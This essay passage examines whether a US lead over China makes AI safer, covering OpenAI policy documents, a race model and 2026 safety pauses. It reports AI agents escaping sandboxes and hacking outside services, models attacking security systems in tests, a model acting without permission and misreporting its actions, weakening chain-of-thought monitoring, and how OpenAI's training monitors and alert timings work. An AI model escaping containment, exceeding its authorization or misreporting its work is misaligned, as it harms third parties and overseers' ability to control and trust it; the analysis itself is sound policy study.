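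The argument that OpenAI has left out appears in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, a month before Altman's op-ed. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that April.

Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in a much shorter time. Researchers would then need time to check that each system was safe before using it to build the next. A project two years ahead of China could use part of its lead for safety and still finish first, but a project only two months ahead would have no time to spare.

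Suppose tests show that a new model deceives its operators, and the developer needs four months to find out why and fix it. With the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated in April 2026, the developer would still be four months ahead afterwards, but with a two-month lead it would be two months behind. A longer lead makes it easier for a developer to be cautious, but the developer still has to choose caution.

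This argument does not appear in the passages of Altman's op-ed that Losey quoted, in the October 2024 statement, in the 2025 account of safety and alignment, or in OpenAI's statements on superintelligence from November 2025 and September 2026. It would fit best in the last two, which discuss slowing down at length.

OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" in *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025. It wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as systems approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable successors. It also wanted the leading developers to share safety research and find ways to reduce race dynamics. Ten days earlier, Lehane had asked the White House for far more power generation to keep up with China. A country could build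 capacity while negotiating a slowdown, but OpenAI did not connect the two requests.

The following year, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote more bluntly in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). One of his reasons was that OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a problem, and that this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write.

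Pachocki proposed that OpenAI withhold further scaling when necessary, that other labs also slow down voluntarily, and that auditors, governments or international bodies eventually enforce common safety bars. He did not mention China or an American lead. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against dangerous AI, but he warned against letting that become "an excuse for recklessness".

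#### Why the argument may be missing

OpenAI has not explained the omission, but one possible reason is that its closest competitors are American. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving over what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. A US lead over China does not let either company slow down without losing ground to the other. They could use the lead only by slowing down together, through a law or an agreement. Aschenbrenner's version avoids this problem because he expected the US government to take charge of the final stage of development.

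OpenAI's view of progress may be another reason. In the 2025 safety account, the company wrote that it had once thought of AGI as a sudden leap that it could only practice for in advance, but now expected gradual improvement. If progress is gradual, there is no obvious moment to use a lead, and developers learn by releasing each model and watching what happens. In his April 2026 principles, Altman wrote that society has to adapt to each level of AI capability and "that requires time", but he expected to gain that time by releasing models in stages.

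This reason was weaker by June 2026, when OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement and expected it to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations. That is close to the period Aschenbrenner had in mind. OpenAI now accepts more of his premises than it did in 2025, but it has responded by calling for joint standards rather than explaining how it would use a lead.

#### Chips and cyber defense

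In its June 2026 proposal, OpenAI asked the government to protect America's advantage in compute with stronger export controls and more investment, and called this leadership "also a frontier safety strategy". No other document discussed here links a US lead to frontier safety as directly.

OpenAI said that computing capacity would let the United States "evaluate, govern, and deploy frontier AI systems when national security demands it". Evaluation does take chips, but Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading American models even though Britain is not in the lead. The point about governing is stronger, because a model that an American company trains in Texas falls under American law. A larger American share of the frontier therefore lets Congress regulate more of it, if it wants to. OpenAI did not mention using the lead to wait.

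In the other passage, on cyber defense, Lehane cited Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive capabilities become widespread. The window lasts as long as defenders have better models than attackers can get. If attackers had to wait for a Chinese open-weight model to catch up, and the eight-month estimate held, a hospital or power company would have about eight months to find and fix its weak points.

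OpenAI argues that a lead gives it time. But defenders have to use the strongest model as soon as possible, while developers worried about loss of control have to keep it out of use until they understand it. OpenAI can meet both needs only if it can release a model to defenders without trusting it much, for example by restricting which systems the model can access.

### When a rival is careless

OpenAI's formal safety rules take competitors into account. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could open a new route to such harm. OpenAI promises not to release a High model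 until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For Critical models it also requires safeguards during development, and its guideline is to halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

A clause headed "Marginal risk" allows for exceptions. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It sets three conditions:

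- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

The reasoning is that if anyone can download a model that gives real help with making a pathogen, blocking the same help in ChatGPT stops few terrorists, because they can use the other model instead. Refusing may then deprive legitimate biologists of a useful tool for very little gain in safety.

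The clause doesn't mention any country, so an American competitor could trigger it as easily as a Chinese one. But it does imply that being ahead has a safety benefit. As long as every rival is too far behind to build a High or Critical model, none can release one carelessly, and OpenAI has no grounds to relax its own rules. This benefit depends on OpenAI's lead over all its rivals, including American ones, so even a US lead of several years over China would not guarantee it.

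The protection also weakens when it is most needed, because the requirement to be more protective than the rival sets no fixed minimum. If the rival's model is open-weight and has no working safeguards, almost anything OpenAI does will meet the requirement. The main limit is the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

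The substitution argument fits misuse much better than loss of control. A terrorist who already has one capable model gains little from a second, but two AI systems that resist correction are worse than one, and a rival's failure doesn't make OpenAI's model easier to control. The clause doesn't make this distinction, even though it covers self-improvement, where loss of control is a central worry. An honest assessment of overall risk should rule out lowering safeguards against a model's own misbehavior.

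OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions apply only to the marginal risk clause. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, which would give outsiders some chance to notice if a competitor's standards had influenced a decision.

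In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework after slowing some of its training. It described the delay as costly but did not mention rivals, a lead or the marginal risk clause.

### Paying for safety and learning

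OpenAI has long argued that safety researchers need access to the strongest models. In its 2023 essay on planning for AGI, it wrote that its best safety work had "come from working with our most capable models". Pachocki gave two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, was key to making early AI assistants behave well. Monitoring chains of thought became possible only once models reasoned in words.

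In its 2025 safety account, OpenAI extended the argument from research to release, writing that under gradual progress "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because real use exposes problems that laboratory tests miss. It cited its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of the outsized caution it had left behind. The Decoder reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and learned as it went, as it now recommends. If Brundage is right, developers can learn from deployment while moving cautiously, so the benefits of learning are a poor argument for speed.

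None of this depends on a US lead. Researchers need a frontier model to study, but they don't benefit when researchers elsewhere lack one. If OpenAI and a Chinese lab had equally capable systems, both could look for ways to control them, and each could use what the other published. A lead held by Google or Anthropic would also be a US lead, but it would give OpenAI's researchers nothing new to study.

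The claim that a lead provides the resources for safety work is harder to find. Safety work can require a lot of compute. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitored. A developer with plenty of chips can handle that more easily than one that is short of them, but OpenAI did not connect this to America's compute advantage.

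In his April 2026 principles, Altman promised significant use of the OpenAI Foundation's resources to address new risks. The foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in the company, so commercial success could pay for more of this work. But he attributed OpenAI's large compute purchases to a belief in "universal prosperity". These passages don't commit the company to spending more on safety as its lead or revenue grows.

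### Could OpenAI stand aside for a Chinese project?

The stop-and-assist clause is the one part of OpenAI's early thinking under which it would give up a lead for safety. Its wording would allow a Chinese developer to qualify, but OpenAI's later view that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to alter its models makes this nearly impossible. If the state can overrule any Chinese developer, one with good values and better safeguards than OpenAI's could still fail to qualify.

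Serious arguments support that conclusion. Helping a one-party state reach AGI might concentrate power in the way the Charter tells OpenAI to avoid. OpenAI would also probably need an American export license to help.

The case against it starts from the clause's purpose, which was to prevent a late race without time for precautions. Congress could slow down two American companies by law, but no government could order both an American and a Chinese company to slow down. The clause would therefore be most valuable in a race between an American and a Chinese company, where OpenAI is least likely to use it.

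The promise also has two parts, to stop competing and to start helping, and OpenAI could do the first without giving a Chinese lab any technology. But it would have to believe that a Chinese success was better than a reckless race, and since 2024 it has publicly argued that the United States must win. OpenAI does not address, in any of the documents discussed here, whether a Chinese project could qualify.

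Joint limits are more realistic, and OpenAI's 2026 statements move toward them. Altman expects periods of working with "other AGI efforts" before going further, and Lehane called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In June OpenAI had written that "democratic nations" should work together on compatible safety frameworks, which would leave China out. But it also hoped for "confidence-building measures" that would let governments assess whether others were carrying out agreed safeguards. Diplomats have long used that term for arrangements between adversaries. Such limits would require OpenAI to be able to check what Chinese developers were doing, but not to approve of Chinese values.

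### The most defensible claim

A careful version of OpenAI's position would be that a US lead lowers the chance that an authoritarian government will be first to control the most powerful AI, and gives the United States more say over the rules that other countries adopt. A lead cannot make a model do what its developers intend, but it can reduce the downsides of delay, as Aschenbrenner argued, if American developers agree to delay or their government requires it.

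Altman's "unless" is a stronger claim than that. To defend it, OpenAI would have to show that democracies handle AI's risks better than other governments do. It tried to in June 2026, arguing that democracies are "uniquely positioned" to develop powerful AI responsibly because they have transparency and independent oversight and can correct course through representative government. It also listed loss of control among the dangers that a federal framework should address, which it had not done in its March 2025 submission to the White House.

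This is the best reason OpenAI has given for thinking that a US lead would make AI safer, but it depends on the oversight existing. In the same proposal, OpenAI asked Congress to require CAISI to test the most capable models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Federal testers would have no power to block a release, as in OpenAI's voluntary scheme of March 2025. By September Lehane wanted governments to set shared thresholds for when development should slow or stop. If such thresholds were in force, American officials could require a developer to use its lead for safety, which would otherwise be the company's choice.

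## Does a lead make AI development safer?

Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead lets a developer take more care has an older, mathematical version. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It assumes that a team can move faster by skipping precautions, and calculates how much care the teams would take. In the model, a lead makes development safer, but how much safer depends on how strongly the teams object to losing to one another.

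### The race model

Each team has a level of capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing one.

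A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by an amount D, the leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake it.

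1. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival starts D behind, so it can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D.
2. If the rival does this, it wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability just under s − D. That is also its expected payoff.
3. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking therefore pays when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.
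5. The leader can raise its safety as far as D/e before the rival has a reason to overtake. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

The leader's safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and D/e, the result Armstrong and colleagues gave for teams with full information.

Suppose the lead is 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If it chose 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20 percent chance of success to losing, which gives it nothing. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the rival has no reason to overtake even a completely safe leader, and the risk is zero.

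The table gives the risk of disaster for some other leads.

| Lead (D) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The risk falls in every column as the lead grows, which supports the idea that a lead makes AI development safer. But an extra 0.1 of lead reduces the risk by 10 percentage points when enmity is 1, compared with 20 points when it is 0.5. A policy that extends the lead but makes the rival more afraid of losing can therefore increase the risk for everyone. For example, if the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.5 but enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk goes up from 40 to 50 percent.

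### Whose enmity matters?

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the rival's. If the United States is ahead, its caution is limited by how much China would mind an American victory. American fears about a Chinese victory affect the result indirectly, by shaping what Americans say and do, which Chinese leaders then react to.

Enmity can be reasonable. If the Chinese government would use advanced AI to repress its citizens and coerce other countries, as Altman argued in 2024, Americans have good reason to mind a Chinese victory a great deal. A Chinese official who reads that the United States intends to stay ahead and set the rules also has reason to mind an American one. Altman's more recent wish for people outside America to share the benefits would make the race safer if the Chinese government believed it, because losing is less bad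 for a team that still gets a share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to share extremely large profits, which would help for the same reason.

Enmity may also differ between rivals, which Armstrong and colleagues mentioned but did not work out. Suppose an American company leads a second American company by 0.05 and a Chinese company by 0.3, and that the second American company's enmity is 0.2 while the Chinese company's is 0.9. The second American company would overtake if the leader's safety rose above 0.25, and the Chinese company would do so only above 0.33, so a longer lead over China would not make the leader any more careful. If the second American company were 0.1 behind instead, it would overtake only above 0.5, and the Chinese company's threshold of 0.33 would limit the leader's safety. OpenAI's argument for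 a US lead depends on something like this second situation.

In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 percent when nobody knows and 67 percent when everybody does, because teams that know the race is close cut their precautions to the minimum. Published government tests of Chinese models could therefore make a race more dangerous. However, Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy hinders trust and makes agreements harder to reach.

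Both sides would gain a lot from an agreement on safety. In the same two-team example, each team can expect a payoff of only 1/6 from racing with full information, before it learns who is ahead. If both could commit to complete safety, each would win half the time with no risk of disaster, and its expected payoff would be 1/2.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers only one of the four ways a lead might reduce risk, which is by giving the leader more time. It also assumes that teams choose their precautions once, that the first AI determines the outcome, and that a careless team that comes second does no harm. In reality, developers release one AI system after another. The real situation is also worse than the model in one respect, since a reckless company in second place can still cause a disaster unless the careful winner can stop it.

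The model also assumes that a team knows how to be completely safe and only has to commit the resources. Pachocki's warning that no lab has solved alignment suggests otherwise. If the methods don't exist yet, a developer can use its lead to look for them but may not find them.

In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but some safety work also makes products better. Human feedback, for example, made early AI assistants both safer and more useful. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that developers would have to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world. Another idea in the discussion was to add a government regulator. Either change would make safety depend less on a lead. A regulator that enforced a minimum safety level of 0.8 on both teams would keep the risk at or below 20 percent however close the race was. Such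 a rule is much harder to arrange between two countries than between two companies in one country.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms can sustain a slower pace more easily when safety research advances faster, the danger is greater or they are more patient. Under some conditions, though, the only stable outcome is that both race forever. In one version of the model, racing remains stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, so faster safety research doesn't guarantee that competitors will slow down.

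### How large is the US lead?

Applying the race model to the real lead requires knowing how long full precautions take, which nobody knows. If they took two years, an eight-month lead would be about 0.33 on the model's scale, and with enmity at 1 the risk of disaster would be about 67 percent. If they took eight months, the same lead would leave enough time for all of them.

The size of the lead is easier to estimate than its effect on safety. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind as of April 2026. The two organizations used different tests, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the gap was well under a year.

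The most recent government test, which CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026, covered only hacking and did not express the gap in months. Kimi K3 clearly trailed the strongest American models, but it completed one full attack, which matters more to a potential victim than the model's average performance.

There are also forecasts of when China will match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed the American government in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, predicted that China would have an equivalent by the end of the year. IAPS, an American think tank, expected one in February 2027. Those dates imply a gap of roughly eight to ten months. The co-founder had an obvious interest in sounding confident, but the think tank's date is only a little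 later.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test or at least know about. A company's best internal model may be months ahead of anything it has released, and nobody has published a comparison of American and Chinese internal models. The figures also measure only capability, not how many people use the models.

### Altman's account of China's progress

Altman has described the gap between the United States and China differently at different times. *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025) reports that in August 2025, at a dinner with reporters in San Francisco and in remarks published a few days later, he warned that the United States was misjudging how fast and how broadly China was advancing in AI. He expected the contest to be more complicated than who was ahead. "There's inference capacity, where China probably can build faster," he told CNBC, according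 to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won’t hold back*, and he listed research and products as separate layers. Inference, or running finished models, takes a great deal of electricity, which China has in abundance.

In February 2026 Sam Altman called the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable". eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026) reported that he thought they were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others.

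By October 2026 he sounded more confident. He ranked OpenAI's best internal model far above any Chinese one and described a clear generational gap between OpenAI and comparable Chinese companies, though according to Huxiu he found the gap hard to express in months.

These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. In February he was talking about Chinese technology companies in general, and in October about the best models at a handful of developers. OpenAI may also have pulled further ahead by then. But he can only guess at China's internal models, so the October claim is weaker evidence than the published tests.

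If OpenAI is a generation ahead, the argument that caution would let China win is much weaker. Altman's account in October therefore supports a slower pace better than the one he gave in August 2025.

### Altman's doubts about chip controls

American export controls are the most direct attempt to preserve the lead, and Altman has doubted them since at least August 2025, when he told reporters, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He thought the government might control the wrong thing, or Chinese companies might build their own chip factories or find other ways around the rules.

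Tom's Hardware cited allegations that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips into China in a single quarter. That is small compared with American spending, since OpenAI's data-center plans alone came to about $33 billion a quarter. If the allegation is accurate and fairly complete, smugglers were evading the export controls, but the controls still left Chinese developers with far fewer chips than they would otherwise have bought.

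In October 2026 Altman's objection was broader. According to Huxiu, he thought officials were using Cold War ideas and treating AI chips like uranium centrifuges. The comparison holds in one important way, because governments can track both kinds of machine, although model weights are easier to move than uranium. Amodei, whom The Next Web contrasted with Altman, had called for "well-enforced export controls" in January 2025.

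OpenAI seems to have moved toward Altman's view. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the company had stopped pressing for strict limits on chip sales to China. Politico's sources were congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of OpenAI's position, and The Next Web had not verified their account. Members of Congress who are tough on China had been counting on OpenAI's support to add new chip restrictions to the annual defense bill after the midterm elections. One aide said OpenAI's position had become "a bit more fuzzy".

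Stan also traced a change in OpenAI's public wording. In March 2025 the company supported "strict export controls" on China, while its June 2026 proposal has a single line about strengthening controls and doesn't name China. She counted the October 2025 letter to the White House as part of this change because it asked for looser export rules, but that example is weak because the request concerned safety testing, not chip sales.

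OpenAI has commercial reasons for its silence. Nvidia, which opposes the new restrictions, completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data center in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. One lobbyist told Politico that there was "no appetite to challenge the president", who is close to Nvidia's chief executive. But Altman expressed his doubts six months before the Nvidia investment closed, so they may be sincere. Whatever the motive, the silence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim in June that protecting America's compute advantage is a safety strategy, because if the claim is true, the company has stopped lobbying for one of its own safety measures.

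### Is China in the race?

Some critics question whether the race Altman describes exists. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, and he thought its policies put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. He also warned that the story of a race helps American companies resist regulation and could provoke a real one.

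Some of Beijing's decisions since then fit his argument. In *State control*, an opinion article published in the summer of 2026, Wang and Gewirtz reported that the Chinese government had blocked companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips to favor domestic chips, and had restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers. A government that wanted above all else to reach superintelligence first would probably let its companies buy all the Nvidia chips they could get. Wang and Gewirtz argued that the contest between governments and their own AI companies had become more acute than the one between the United States and China.

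China could prefer domestic chips and still be competing over the long term, accepting weaker models now so that the United States can't cut off its chip supply later. Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models, as the Zhipu co-founder's prediction shows, and the race model applies to companies as well as governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is a stronger objection to Altman's claim that authoritarian governments would spend whatever it took to overtake the United States than to the race model. It also gives American officials a reason to find out what Beijing is aiming for before they assume the worst.

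### Does racing defeat itself?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accepted the assumptions of those who want to race but argued against racing, because a more valuable victory is also more dangerous to pursue. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they argued that if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have every reason to sabotage the project or go to war before it finished. They added that the winner might lose control of what it had built, and that such concentrated power could undermine its own democracy.

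They also described the situation as a trust dilemma. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so promises to hold back are worthless without enforcement. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly disputes that racing is each side's best choice. It argues that the benefits of racing are probably smaller than people think and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

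Which dilemma applies depends largely on how dangerous AI is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a two-player game. If both players always develop safely, each expects 59 points. A player who always develops unsafely expects 121.6 points against a safe opponent and 68 against an unsafe one, but loses everything if there is a disaster. A safe player expects only 5.4 points against an unsafe opponent.

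If the chance of disaster is 30 percent, an unsafe player can expect about 85 points against a safe opponent and 48 against an unsafe one. Both scores are higher than a safe player would get, so both players race, although each would do better if neither did. At 70 percent, an unsafe player can expect only 36 points against a safe opponent, so two safe players have no reason to change. Two unsafe players have no reason to change either, because a player who switched to being safe would get 5.4 points instead of 20. Both outcomes are stable at any risk between about 52 and 92 percent. Above that, being safe is always the better choice.

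People who think that racing to superintelligence would very probably end in disaster should be the most hopeful about an agreement, because each side would want to keep it. OpenAI cannot easily dismiss this argument, since it has itself said that the risks of superintelligence could be catastrophic.

Cooperation in this game depends on both players believing the risk is high. If American leaders put it at 70 percent and Chinese leaders at 30 percent, China would race whatever the United States did, and the Americans would then do better by racing too. Xi Jinping's public call for measures against loss of control is encouraging, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a disaster is. A player who holds back alone also does extremely badly, so neither side would rely on promises it couldn't check. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore a good reason to negotiate and develop ways of verifying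 an agreement, but a much weaker reason for one country to stop on its own.

### What happens if the leader stops?

Supporters of racing often reply that an American pause would only help a less careful rival. President Trump has argued that new restrictions would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*.

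The race model can be adapted to test this reply by having the leader publicly commit to complete safety before its rival chooses a safety level. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity at 1, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.7, so it chooses one just under 0.7 to avoid unnecessary risk. The risk of disaster is then about 30 percent, compared with 70 percent if the leader had raced. With a unilateral pause, the leader therefore loses the race, but a disaster becomes much less likely.

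Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the rival's victory would be for the leader. Racing gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.3, while pausing gives it 0.7 × (1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the rival. Pausing is better if e is below about 0.57, meaning the leader considers a safe Chinese victory less than about 57% as bad as a disaster. Altman has said that authoritarian control of AI would be very bad, but he has never compared it with losing control of AI altogether, and his case for a US lead as a safety measure needs that comparison.

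The calculation also assumes that the rival uses the extra time to be careful. If it kept its safety level at 0.1, the risk would be 90 percent, and the pause would have made things worse. In this example, a pause reduces the danger only if the rival's safety level ends up above 0.3, the level the leader would have chosen in a race. The worry about a less careful rival is therefore sound in principle, but whether it applies here depends on how careful Chinese developers would be with more time.

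There is little evidence on whether a lead makes AI development safer. CAISI's tests found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, and better ones in GLM-5.2. The tests measured how easily people could misuse the models. They provided almost no evidence about whether the developers could control a much more capable system, a problem American developers haven't solved either.

The Chinese government can slow its companies down. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out their rules for generative AI. Developers still have to run a series of tests and submit the results before a release. Most of that effort goes into political and social content, but Sheehan thought the system would adapt to AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country's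 could. Beijing could use the same system to enforce its side of an agreement on loss of control, although the United States would still need a way to check models that China developed in secret.

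## What did OpenAI do when safety and speed conflicted in 2026?

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, once because the US government asked and otherwise because of security failures or its own test results. A lead can make AI development safer only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. In explaining these delays, OpenAI did not say that a lead over China had given it time for them.

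### A launch limited at Washington's request

In June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that officials wanted a slower release so that intelligence agencies could find threats before "rogue foreign governments" got access.

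OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June. It said it had shared the participants' names with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, about 20 companies. Approving names gives the government much more power than receiving them, because officials can decide which customers a private company may serve.

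In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was starting small because its tests could not capture every way people might use the model for hacking, and because complying with the request was "the strongest path to broader availability". It did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. The Information reported that Altman also told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

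CAISI examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the public launch would follow on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay shows that American officials can slow a leading developer without a licensing law, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would choose to use a lead.

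### The August pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It resumed some of this work under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

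A second problem appeared in early August, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The pause was narrower than a full halt in development, though OpenAI could argue that it had specified safeguards for the work that continued.

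Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety work.

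On 18 August OpenAI announced that its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra in early September, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI also changed how it monitors models in training. Before July it had concentrated on the runs it thought riskiest. Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

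It is hard to tell how much safer Astra became during the delay. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it could not solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

Britain's AI Security Institute, however, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on simulated software suppliers, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI had also run its own test without cyber safeguards, so the filters do not explain why the results differ. It is more likely that the tests measured different behavior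 and that OpenAI had fixed the kind of failure it already knew about.

### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September another OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training that was supposed to be offline. Mint reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alert was on time by the August standard, but if staff had classed the incident as a likely breach of a critical boundary, their instructions required them to stop the run much sooner.

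OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes (isolated test environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws. It also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which an earlier review had uncovered.

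When OpenAI explained the restart on 23 October, it said it would keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it had better safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This restriction could set the company back more than the 11-day pause did, since models that will work online may learn less well without access to real websites.

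During the same pause, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking for permission or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

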